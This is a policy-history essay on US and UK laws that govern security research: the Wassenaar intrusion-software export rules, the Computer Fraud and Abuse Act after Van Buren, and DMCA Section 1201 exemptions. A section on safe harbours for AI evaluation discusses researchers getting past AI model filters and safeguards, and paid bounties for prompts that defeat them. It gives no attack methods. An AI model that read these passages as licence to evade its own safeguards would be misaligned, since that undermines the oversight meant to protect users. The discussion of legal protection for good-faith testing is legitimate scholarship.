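The other concerned "intrusion software", which the members defined as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. The software also had to either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that the program ran instructions from outside.

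The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console from which a police officer runs spyware on a suspect's phone. They also controlled the "technology" required to develop intrusion software, which in practice meant unpublished know-how. They did not control intrusion software itself, because people with infected computers spread it unknowingly, and nobody wanted to make someone an illegal exporter for forwarding an infected email.

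### A bug report that needed a licence

The US Commerce Department usually puts Wassenaar changes straight into force. While drafting this one, its officials began to worry that the technology entry covered much more than they had understood, according to *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), by the assistant secretary in charge. In May 2015 they took the unprecedented step of publishing a draft for comment. The draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015), would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and in it the bureau admitted that the effect on business was "unknown".

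Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. To show that it matters, she writes a short program, called a proof of concept, that gets past the router's protections and makes it run a harmless command. Those two features make it intrusion software. She could send the company the program alone, because the draft did not control intrusion software itself. But the German engineers may need to know how the attack works before they can write a lasting fix, and her explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, which the draft did control. Under the draft, this technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

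She would therefore need a licence to explain the flaw to the one company able to fix it. The department estimated that the application form took 58 minutes, but she would also have to write a letter describing what her work could do, and officials could ask for source code. They might well refuse, because the draft presumed refusal for items with "zero-day" capabilities, and her flaw was a zero-day, meaning that no fix existed yet. Published information was exempt, so she could avoid the rule by publishing everything, but attackers would then learn of the flaw as soon as the manufacturer did.

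American export law treats sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, so the researcher might need a licence even to discuss the flaw with a colleague at the next desk. The department expected to issue broad licences to some users and to treat American companies' foreign subsidiaries favourably. It offered no exception for research, and it withdrew the one that normally covers mass-market software.

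### Who objected

The department received more than 260 comments, and Wolf called nearly all of them negative. Some commenters thought the definition of intrusion software was so broad that it covered tools for cleaning infected machines. Others objected to the paperwork for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems and report what they find. Many feared that the technology entry would cripple research.

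In July, competing security vendors announced the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity. Its founders included Symantec, FireEye, Synack, WhiteHat and Ionic Security, according to Help Net Security's *Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity fights proposed export control regulations*. Synack connected companies with freelance hackers who looked for flaws. More than 70 per cent of its researchers were outside the United States, and its chief executive said the rule would bar the company from using their expertise. That was an exaggeration, since the draft required a licence rather than prohibiting the work, but Synack relied on quick reports from freelancers and could hardly wait months for each one.

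Cheri McGuire (2016), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Cheri F. McGuire*, put Symantec's case to Congress. The company, then the largest seller of security software, filed fewer than a dozen export licence applications a year and expected to need about 1,000 more at first under the draft rules. Collecting the information for a new application would take six months. She also pointed out that Symantec's antivirus products hook into the operating system much as a "rootkit" does. Rootkits are a kind of hidden software, and the draft also presumed that licences for them would be refused.

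Google filed its own objections. According to SecurityWeek, the company asked for a flowchart to show people without lawyers when they needed a licence, and asked the Wassenaar members to fix the text that December. Ten trade associations signed a joint letter that accepted the aim of the rule but warned that it could weaken security. Banks worried about testing their own foreign branches under the rule.

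Independent researchers had less money at stake. Sergey Bratus (2015), a Dartmouth College academic with strong industry ties, told the department that its language was overbroad and vague, and that its published answers to questions had not fixed either problem.

### The campaigners' case and the Hacking Team leak

On 5 July 2015, two weeks before the deadline for comments, someone broke into Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments, and published about 400 gigabytes of its files. The campaigners' comment listed Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan among Hacking Team's clients, along with Sudan and Russia, which were under sanctions. Campaigners had spent years gathering such evidence from infected phones and victims' testimony, and the leak gave them the seller's own records.

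The leak strengthened the campaigners' argument that spyware sales should be reviewed in advance. The spyware was expensive, needed continuing support from the vendor and went to a small number of government buyers, so a licensing office would have few transactions to examine. Even when officials approved a sale, the application would leave a record of who had bought what. The campaigners conceded that controls would not solve the whole problem and would not apply to producers outside the arrangement.

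The files also contained working attacks on unpatched flaws, including one in Adobe Flash that criminals were exploiting within days. Defenders had to share technical details across borders quickly, as the vendors said they must.

Anderson and the five groups, which included EFF and Human Rights Watch, wanted a control but opposed the draft as written. In *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (Anderson 2014), several of the same people had praised the government for acting but warned that loose wording could stifle research. Anderson and the groups now asked the government to restore the mass-market exception, issue broad permissions for private users of testing tools, and apply the technology entry only to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes. They added that the American draft was stricter than other members' rules and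 would therefore burden Americans without protecting more dissidents. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, Privacy International, a British group that had campaigned for the controls, also found the protection for research weak.

### Rewriting the text

The department gave up the draft that summer. In December 2015, 125 members of Congress wrote to the White House to complain, and in January 2016 Wolf told Congress that the draft would never become final. At the same hearing, Vann Van Diepen of the State Department said the proposal had "missed the mark" (*Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, 2016). His colleague Ann Ganzer said the government would have negotiated differently with the information she now had, according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

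Officials and vendors still disagreed about the remedy. Van Diepen noted that the entry sat on the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which left governments free to soften it at home, and that most other members had applied it for over a year "without apparent controversy". McGuire thought the fault lay in the 2013 text. Attackers and defenders used the same tools, she argued, so no technical description could separate them, and exceptions were "impossible to develop, enforce, and consistently apply". (The same difficulty returned in 2026 with AI models that find software flaws.)

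In March 2016 the commerce secretary announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls. Two practitioners joined the talks in June: Iain Mulholland, an executive at the software company VMware, and Katie Moussouris, a former policy chief of HackerOne, which helps companies receive reports from outside hackers. Moussouris had called the text a "dragnet", but after joining the delegation she said that matters were less dire than outsiders had been led to believe.

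The other members rejected narrower wording in December 2016 but agreed to narrower wording a year later. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that software now had to be specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas previously it only had to communicate with it. The new wording also exempted ordinary software updates and technology that people exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

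Arms control officials dislike exemptions that depend on what the user intends, because a dishonest exporter can claim a good purpose. Moussouris said in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy* that concrete examples won them over, including WannaCry, a worm that had locked computers around the world that May. The people fighting it had probably sent its code to one another across borders, and such emergencies would overwhelm any licensing office. Most of the work then went into definitions, since the members could not agree whether "technology" included software.

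The United States took almost four more years to write the new text into its own rules. *Information Security Controls* (2021) set out those rules in the Federal Register in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. They included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover countries under the strictest sanctions, or government buyers in a long list of countries that the US has security concerns about. For a shorter list, including China and Russia, it also excludes many private buyers. Exporters may not use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission.

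| Transaction | Licence under the 2015 draft? | Licence under the 2021 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher explains an unpublished flaw to a German manufacturer | Yes | No, because it is vulnerability disclosure |
| Company sells a controlled testing tool to a French bank | Yes | No |
| Company sells the same tool to a Saudi ministry | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer in California explains an attack method to a foreign colleague there | Yes | Usually not |

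The third row describes the sale that campaigners had worried about since 2011, and the later rule still covers it. However, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, described the rule's exception as so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow subset of exporters.

### What the delay cost

More than eight years passed between the Wassenaar agreement and a working American rule, and the spyware trade grew in that time. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment later counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. The best-known seller was NSO Group, an Israeli firm whose Pegasus software could take over a phone without its owner touching anything. In 2016 researchers caught an NSO customer trying to plant Pegasus on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United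 Arab Emirates. In 2019 WhatsApp accused NSO of attacking about 1,400 WhatsApp users. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its new rule, the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to NSO and could expect a refusal. The department said foreign governments had used NSO's spyware against journalists, activists and embassy workers.

An earlier American rule would probably not have stopped NSO, since the United States does not license Israeli exports. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its law automatically adopts the Wassenaar lists, and its defence ministry approved NSO's sales. The Commerce Department said the 2013 entry was meant for Hacking Team, Gamma and the French firm Vupen, which were all European. Italy had the control in force and still gave Hacking Team a blanket licence to sell worldwide.

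The licensing requirement still gave governments a legal tool when they wanted to act. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's blanket licence in 2016, after the leak. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher over a suspected unlicensed sale to Turkey, and the company became insolvent in 2022. In the United States, three former intelligence and military personnel admitted in 2021 that they had hacked for the United Arab Emirates, and prosecutors used the older arms export rules against them. The press reported that an American firm had sold the group a way into iPhones. A sensible rule on hacking tools might have made such a sale riskier, although attack code on its own was outside the Wassenaar entry. The delay probably did some harm, but much less than the growth of the trade might suggest.

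A better rule might well have come without the coalition. Commerce had doubts before any company complained, and civil liberties groups and academics raised the main objections themselves. In July 2015 the campaigners proposed leaving private users mostly alone and examining sales to governments, which is close to what Commerce adopted six years later. The department could probably have written a licence exception in 2016, since it did not need the other members' consent to do so.

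The companies insisted on reopening the text, which slowed the process but also protected researchers in other member countries, whom an American exception would not have covered. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that every member except the United States had already put the old wording into force. The delay between 2017 and 2021 is harder to blame on anyone outside government, though Symantec was still asking for a narrower definition when the new text appeared.

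### What the vendors stood to lose

The security companies wanted to avoid licensing costs and delays. Small firms without export lawyers would have suffered most, so by opposing the rule, the large firms were not trying to gain an advantage over smaller rivals. The targets of spyware most needed a rule, but few of them were in a position to write to the Commerce Department.

Human rights groups spoke for those targets, and their opposition is much better evidence against the draft than Symantec's. They had asked for controls and had just seen the Hacking Team files confirm their fears, so they had strong reason to accept an imperfect rule. The officials who admitted they had got it wrong were also speaking against their own interest.

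An outsider could check the coalition's main claim by reading the draft, which listed penetration-testing products and vulnerability research as covered. McGuire's forecast that the rule would "devastate" the industry is harder to check because the rule never took effect, and other members' milder versions are an imperfect test. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan, saying it could not handle the licences in time, even though Japan had exempted nearly every security product. That suggests real trouble for researchers, but far short of devastation. McGuire also claimed that exceptions were impossible, but exemptions were made within two years, and Symantec welcomed them as "a big step forward". She had been right, though, that any solution would have to depend on the user's purpose.

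The vendors were slower than the campaigners to offer an alternative. McGuire recommended renegotiation, more money for prosecutors and sanctions against abusers. The 2021 listing of NSO resembled her last suggestion, because it targeted one company's conduct rather than a technology. In December 2020, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and VMware had filed a brief supporting WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO. Some large firms therefore did oppose the spyware trade, whose victims included their own customers, when no licensing burden was at stake.

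Joining the coalition required little of its members. Moussouris and Mulholland contributed more, spending 18 months in the negotiations to repair the rule. By 2017, the coalition had grown to include Intel, Microsoft, Philips and the arms maker Raytheon, according to the software trade group BSA (2017). The members BSA listed did not include the spyware sellers that Commerce had named or the large European security vendors. Those vendors sold similar defensive products and were already subject to the 2013 text, usually under gentler national rules than the one Commerce had drafted.

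## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and good-faith hackers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, governed whether a researcher could look for a flaw, while the export rules governed what she could tell a foreign company about it. The technology industry never united over the Act. Some companies wanted it narrower, while others lobbied to keep it broad or used it in court, so it makes a useful comparison with the disputes in which rivals agreed.

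### Two phrases and a website's terms

Congress passed a limited computer crime law in 1984 and expanded it into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that the act's reach depends on two phrases. The first covers people who use a computer "without authorization", which Congress left undefined and courts generally apply to outsiders such as hackers. The second covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which Congress defined as using permitted access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

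The definition leaves open who decides what a user is entitled to. The answer matters for nearly every website, because courts treat any computer connected to the internet as protected under the act. Companies can also sue under it, and courts interpret it the same way in civil and criminal cases. A ruling in a company's suit against a salesman who took a customer list could therefore determine whether a researcher had committed a crime.

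A researcher who suspects that a job website shows women lower-paid work might create two profiles that differ only in sex and compare the results. If the site's terms of service forbid false profiles, then on a broad reading of the act she exceeds her authorized access, because the company decides through its terms what users are entitled to see. A company that doesn't want to be tested could then make the test a federal crime by adding a sentence to its terms.

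Before 2021, four federal appeals courts had adopted some form of the broad reading and at least three had rejected it. Prosecutors had also used the broad reading to charge Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped torment a 13-year-old girl through a false MySpace profile. The girl killed herself. In 2009 a judge threw out Drew's conviction, reasoning that the law would be too vague if breaking a website's terms were enough to violate it.

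### Aaron's Law

In 2011 federal prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, with downloading millions of academic articles through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. Most of the charges they eventually brought were under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before his trial. That June Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced Aaron's Law, which would have changed the act so that breaking a website's terms or an employer's computer policy was no longer enough for an offence. Computer security experts wrote to Congress in support. But Bob Goodlatte, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, would not let the committee debate or vote on the bill, according to Reason's *'Aaron's Law' to Reform Terribly Abused Anti-Hacking Regs Languishes in Congress*. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2015, but it did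 not pass.

Brian Knappenberger, who made a documentary about Swartz, blamed the database company Oracle and its chief executive, Larry Ellison. Motherboard reported his claim that Oracle had financial reasons to keep the act as it was, including being able to pursue competitors aggressively. Techdirt's *CFAA* also named Oracle as the leader of the companies resisting reform, and said those companies used the law partly as a threat against employees. Knappenberger was repeating what others had told him, so his account alone is weak evidence.

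The evidence about Oracle's trade association is firmer. EFF's *What We're Up Against* says the board of the Software & Information Industry Association included executives from Oracle, Adobe, IBM, Red Hat and Intuit. Each of those companies paid the association up to $125,000 a year. It spent $880,000 on lobbying in 2012, though that sum covered all its digital issues. In August 2012, five months before Swartz died, it sent comments to the government. One section, on "preserving and improving" the act, discussed a Senate effort to exclude terms-of-service violations. The association was therefore interested in the law before the campaign in Swartz's name began.

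That does not show that lobbying stopped the bill. In April 2013 a coalition was already opposing a House Judiciary draft that would have expanded the act, which suggests that some on the committee did not need lobbying to oppose narrowing it. The companies also had a legitimate concern, because an engineer who copies designs before joining a rival does real damage. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Trade Secret Reform Continues With Two New Attempts to Improve Protection* (2013) warned the firm's clients that the bill would remove federal protection when someone who misused information had breached only an employer's policy. In 2016 Congress met much of this concern by giving employers a direct federal claim for stolen trade secrets, but it still did not narrow the hacking act.

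### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court did part of what Aaron's Law would have done. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money in an FBI sting to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database only for police work. Lower courts upheld his conviction for exceeding authorized access, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed it, six to three.

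Much depended on the word "so" in the definition. The government took "entitled so to obtain" to mean entitled in the particular circumstances, and nobody is entitled to search a police database in exchange for a bribe. Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett read "so" as referring to the only method the definition had already mentioned, using a computer one is authorized to access. Under that reading, the question was whether Van Buren could obtain the record on that computer at all, and he could.

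Barrett called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", which asks whether a person can enter a system and the particular area within it, regardless of their purpose. She added that the government's reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens", such as people who embellish a dating profile. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a car but may not take it for a joyride.

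### The companies on each side

The Supreme Court's docket, *Nathan Van Buren, Petitioner v. United States* (2019), lists many amicus briefs. Mozilla, Atlassian and Shopify filed one for the narrow reading. A group of security researchers filed another with Bugcrowd, which pays outside hackers on behalf of client companies, and the security firms Rapid7 and Tenable. Defence lawyers, journalists and the legal scholar Orin Kerr took the same side, as did two associations of businesses that service or reprocess medical devices.

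Voatz, which made a smartphone voting app, filed a brief supporting the broad reading. The researchers' brief had used the company as an example. In February 2020, three MIT researchers had published an analysis showing that an attacker could alter or expose votes cast through the app. In its *Statement on Amicus Brief*, Voatz said that the researchers' side wanted an "unfettered ability to attack live systems" and that the company should be concentrating on security during an election.

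Voatz had a point about live systems, since a company under attack can't tell at once whether the intruder means well. But it described the MIT work inaccurately. The researchers had reverse-engineered the app and run it against a server they built, so they never touched a live election. An audit that Voatz had helped commission confirmed their main findings a month later. Members of the security community replied in *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2020) that the company had a documented history of hostility to research and had ignored the harm a broad law would do.

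### What the ruling left open

The researcher with two false profiles is now probably safe from prosecution under the act, because the website gave access to anyone who signed in. If she steals a password, she commits a crime on either reading. A common security test falls between these cases. She notices that the web address of her account page ends in a number, changes the number and sees a stranger's records.

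Lower courts have disagreed about this sort of conduct, according to Berris. The Ninth Circuit held that a page open to everyone has no gate, in a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a firm that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. A federal court in Utah thought a jury could find against someone who guessed the addresses of pages that he believed should have had passwords. The Supreme Court declined to say in *Van Buren* whether a gate must be technical or could be a term in a contract. The decision helps people who break a company's rules without getting past a barrier, but security researchers often need to test whether a barrier works.

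In May 2022 the Department of Justice partly filled this gap by telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must use the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make that class of device or service safer. Finding flaws in devices to extort their owners does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any charge under the act.

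EFF pointed out that the policy does not bind courts and that a later administration can withdraw it. The law firm Proskauer noted that it does not directly affect state prosecutions or civil suits, though it might influence them. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a reporter who had found that a state website was exposing teachers' Social Security numbers in the code it sent to every visitor's browser. The reporter had told the state and waited for a fix before publishing, and the local prosecutor declined to bring charges.

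Congress could remove these limits, but in July 2025 EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) was still asking for comprehensive reform. (Copyright law is a separate obstacle, with its own exemptions for researchers.)

### Safe harbours for testing AI

Researchers can usually test AI models without breaking into anything, by signing up for an account and typing requests that the company's terms forbid, such as asking a chatbot to help with fraud. The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision makes prosecution for breaking the terms alone unlikely, though it is unclear whether bypassing a filter that blocks certain answers counts as unauthorized access. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

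The company can also close the account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, therefore asked AI developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep ordinary abusers from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

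The 23 researchers had a stake in the matter because they did this kind of testing. Their evidence that people were avoiding the riskiest subjects came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. But the companies' terms were public, and they barred independent research into most sensitive flaws. The group also objected that companies' programmes for approved researchers let the firm being tested choose its testers.

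Several labs had already promised not to pursue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposed customers' chats. OpenAI, which had seen a draft of the proposal, extended its promise to academic research on model safety. Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Later that year Anthropic began paying up to $15,000 for a prompt that defeated its safeguards across many subjects, but only to testers it had invited.

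In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne published a standard promise for AI testing. Companies that choose to adopt it treat good-faith tests of their own AI systems as authorized and agree not to take legal action over them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, cites OECD and EU work that supports immunity for researchers, but only within authorized disclosure frameworks. According to Techdirt's *Security Researcher*, the terms of bug-bounty programmes often give hackers little contractual protection and tend to leave them with the legal risk.

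### Britain's campaign for a defence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorized access to a program or data, even with a good motive. Since 2020, security companies including NCC Group have run the CyberUp campaign for a statutory defence. To decide whether the defence applied, a court would weigh the work's benefit against its harm and consider its proportionality and the researcher's intent and competence.

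These firms sell security testing and research into attackers, so a defence would let them do more paid work. In the campaign's own survey, four in five security professionals said they had worried about breaking the law. In December 2024 the government rejected an attempt in the House of Lords to add a defence to a data bill, saying criminals might exploit it. A year later the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who met certain safeguards. That month Portugal exempted good-faith research from its cybercrime law on strict conditions, including prompt reporting and no financial gain beyond normal pay.

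### Whose product was under test

A company's position on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depended heavily on whose product or data was at risk. Bugcrowd, Rapid7 and Tenable earn money by finding flaws in other companies' systems, while Voatz wanted control over who tested its own systems. In August 2015 Oracle's security chief published a blog post telling customers to stop taking Oracle's software apart to look for flaws, because their licences forbade it. Oracle deleted the post within a day. Mozilla, Atlassian and Shopify are partial exceptions, since they backed researchers who might test their products, but all three already paid outsiders for such testing.

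The narrow reading also helps small competitors. The American Antitrust Institute joined a brief arguing that a broad reading could help companies shut out rivals, and companies still use the act that way. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the act over a browser agent that shopped through customers' own Amazon accounts. The right to sue under the act can also serve the public. WhatsApp used the act against the spyware seller NSO, and in December 2024 a judge found NSO liable.

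Most of the people without a commercial stake supported the narrow reading, and their agreement is better evidence than Bugcrowd's support. But EPIC, the privacy group that had opposed Clipper, supported the government in *Van Buren* because it wanted the act to punish officials who misuse personal records. The narrow reading leaves people in a police database with less protection, unless another law covers the misuse.

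Outsiders could check the reformers' main legal claim by reading the act alongside any website's terms. The government never gave the Court a convincing limit on its own interpretation of the act. Outsiders could also check Voatz's account of the MIT research, and that account proved inaccurate. Oracle's reported influence over Congress remains unproven.

The reformers proposed a test based on technical barriers, and later a good-faith defence. Voatz wanted researchers to work through programmes that the company being tested had authorized, which would reduce confusion during an attack but also let the company refuse the researchers most likely to embarrass it.

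Few of the firms gave up anything by taking their position. HackerOne lost a customer, though probably not a large one, when it dropped Voatz from its platform in March 2020 after Voatz's clashes with researchers. By filing their brief, the security companies also protected their supply of testers.

Google and Microsoft, which had backed Apple in 2016, filed no brief of their own in *Van Buren*. Microsoft owned LinkedIn, which was then using the act against hiQ. Both companies did support WhatsApp against NSO, whose spyware attacked products like theirs.

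## Copyright law and the right to test software and AI models

A researcher can obey the hacking law and still break copyright law. In the Secure Digital Music Initiative, rival record companies and electronics makers worked together on a common way to stop music copying. In September 2000 the group offered the public a prize of up to $10,000 for defeating six candidate technologies. Four of them were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that a device could check for before copying it. The computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and Xerox reported that they had defeated all four. Winners had to keep their methods secret, so the researchers gave up the prize and wrote a paper.

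In April 2001, shortly before Felten's team was due to present its paper, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America, who was also the initiative's secretary, wrote to Felten warning that publication could expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The team withdrew the paper. In June, with EFF's help, it asked a court to declare that it could publish. The industry said it had never meant to sue, the team presented the paper in August, and a judge dismissed the case in November. No court ruled on whether the threat had a legal basis, so the case gave no guidance to researchers who might receive similar letters.

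In 2005, Felten's student Alex Halderman found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs opened security holes in buyers' computers. Before publishing, he spent several weeks consulting university lawyers while people kept playing the discs.

### How the ban works

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids anyone to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban also covers the code in a car's brake controller or an insulin pump if the manufacturer has locked it. A researcher who unlocks that code to look for flaws may never make an unlawful copy. One federal appeals court has held that unlocking is a violation even so, while another has required some link to infringement. The copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each violation, and anyone who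 breaks the ban wilfully for profit risks prison.

Congress included narrow exceptions for research in the act. A cryptographer who relies on the encryption research exception must first try to get permission, and a court may consider her training. The security testing exception requires authorization from the computer's owner. A researcher who buys a car to test is the owner, but a court would also consider whether she used the results solely to protect the owner or shared them directly with the developer, and presenting them at a conference doesn't fit either description well.

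Congress also provided a way to add exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office invites requests for them. Petitioners must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses or probably will within the next three years. Opponents reply, and NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives its view. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Every exemption expires after three years. Supporters once had to prove their case again each time, but since the round that ended in 2018 the Office has renewed exemptions on a short petition unless somebody raises a substantial objection.

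The Librarian can exempt only the act of unlocking. The law separately bans supplying tools for unlocking, and the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian has no authority to lift that ban. A professor who can write her own unlocking program may use it under an exemption, but she would risk a lawsuit if she sold it to a less skilled colleague.

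### The security exemption, round by round

The first security exemptions dealt with copy protection that itself created security flaws. In 2006, after the Sony BMG affair, the Librarian let researchers test music CDs with such protection, and in 2010 he did the same for computer games. A general exemption came only in 2015, at the request of a group of academics that included Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip's safeguard.

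| Rule | What researchers could unlock | Conditions added or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Software in consumer devices, voting machines, cars, and implantable medical devices not used for patients | Testing in a "controlled environment"; no breach of any other law; a 12-month wait, except for voting machines |
| 2018 | Software on any device the researcher had lawfully acquired, or on a system whose owner agreed | List of device types dropped; "controlled" dropped; wait already over |
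| 2021 | Same | Breaking another law no longer forfeits the exemption |
| 2024 | Same | None |

The word "controlled" worried researchers because some systems, such as a building's heating and door locks, can only be tested where they are installed. After 2018, researchers still had to test in an environment designed to avoid harm, but it no longer had to be controlled.

The condition about other laws had a larger effect than its wording suggests. Under the 2015 version, a researcher who broke any other law in the course of her work, perhaps a minor licensing rule, lost the exemption and so violated copyright law as well. Under the 2021 version, she may still be liable for the first breach, for instance under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but she no longer loses the exemption because of it. The Justice Department had supported the change. Its 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers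 took its definition of their work almost word for word from this exemption.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* still requires that researchers unlock software "solely" for good-faith research and use the results "primarily" to make the devices that run it, or their users, safer. In 2021 researchers asked the Office to delete both words, since a scholar may also want to teach or to criticise a company, but it refused. In August 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to Section 1201 itself, which the cryptographer Matthew Green had brought with EFF's help in 2016.

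### What the opponents predicted

In 2015 the opponents of the security exemptions included the carmakers' trade association, General Motors, the tractor maker John Deere, the medical device association AdvaMed and BSA, the software trade group. Film studios, record companies and game publishers, which file together as the Joint Creators, opposed wider exemptions in later rounds, as did the two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Makers of voting machines joined the opposition in 2018.

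Piracy was the argument closest to the law's purpose. In a parallel dispute over repairs, John Deere argued that people who unlocked a vehicle's software could copy music through its entertainment system. Nobody seems to have shown that this happened on any scale, and it was never likely, because there are easier ways to get free music. The exemption also does not protect research results used in a way that helps infringement.

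The argument about safety was much stronger. Somebody who alters a brake controller badly can kill people who never agreed to the risk. In July 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had no product to sell, also asked the Copyright Office to refuse the exemptions for vehicle software, because owners might use them to switch off pollution controls. In 2020 the agency estimated that people had removed or disabled the emissions controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. But the tampering began before the exemption existed, and it relied on ready-made kits. Selling those kits already broke the Clean Air Act, and the research exemption protected neither the sellers nor the drivers.

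Two months after its letter, the agency announced that Volkswagen had hidden software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Engineers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. Other researchers later found the cheating instructions by examining the locked code. Locks on car software had therefore helped a manufacturer hide its pollution, even though they also protected public health.

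Manufacturers also feared that researchers would publish flaws before anyone could fix them. The closest example came in August 2016, when the security firm MedSec gave its findings on St. Jude Medical's heart devices to an investor who was betting against the company's shares. Patients learned of the danger from a financial report, before a fix was available. The exemption can't have caused this, because it did not cover medical devices until its 12-month wait ended two months later. Regulators confirmed flaws the following January, and in August 2017 about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed a software update. The case supports rules on disclosure, but it is poor evidence for stopping the research, since the flaws were real.

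The benefits of independent testing are easier to document. In July 2015, before the exemption, two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2017 hackers at the DEF CON conference began attacking voting machines in public each summer, at an event that Blaze helped found and that relied on the exemption. Within weeks of the first event, Virginia withdrew its remaining touchscreen machines, partly because of what the hackers had found. The Jeep case also shows that the ban did not stop everyone, but nobody can count the flaws that more cautious researchers left alone.

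### The request to test AI models

The security exemption, like the Justice Department's policy on prosecutions, covers searches for flaws that an attacker could use. It may not cover a test of whether a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women.

According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Jonathan Weiss petitioned for the right to bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study their biases, and to share the findings and methods. Supporters asked for the exemption to cover research into other problems too, such as models producing sexually explicit or infringing material. The supporters included a group of academics, HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, whose members included HackerOne, Google and Intel. Boucher, a professional online safety researcher, told the council in a statement that a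 service had banned him for such work. The Justice Department also wrote in support.

NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) set out the government's civilian view, and the agency was willing to back an exemption modelled on the one for security research. The hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), drew familiar opponents, including the two disc-encryption bodies, the Joint Creators and the App Association, a trade group that got more than half its money from Apple, according to a 2022 Bloomberg report. Opponents argued that the petitioners had not met their burden of proof, and in particular had not shown that the research would be lawful under copyright.

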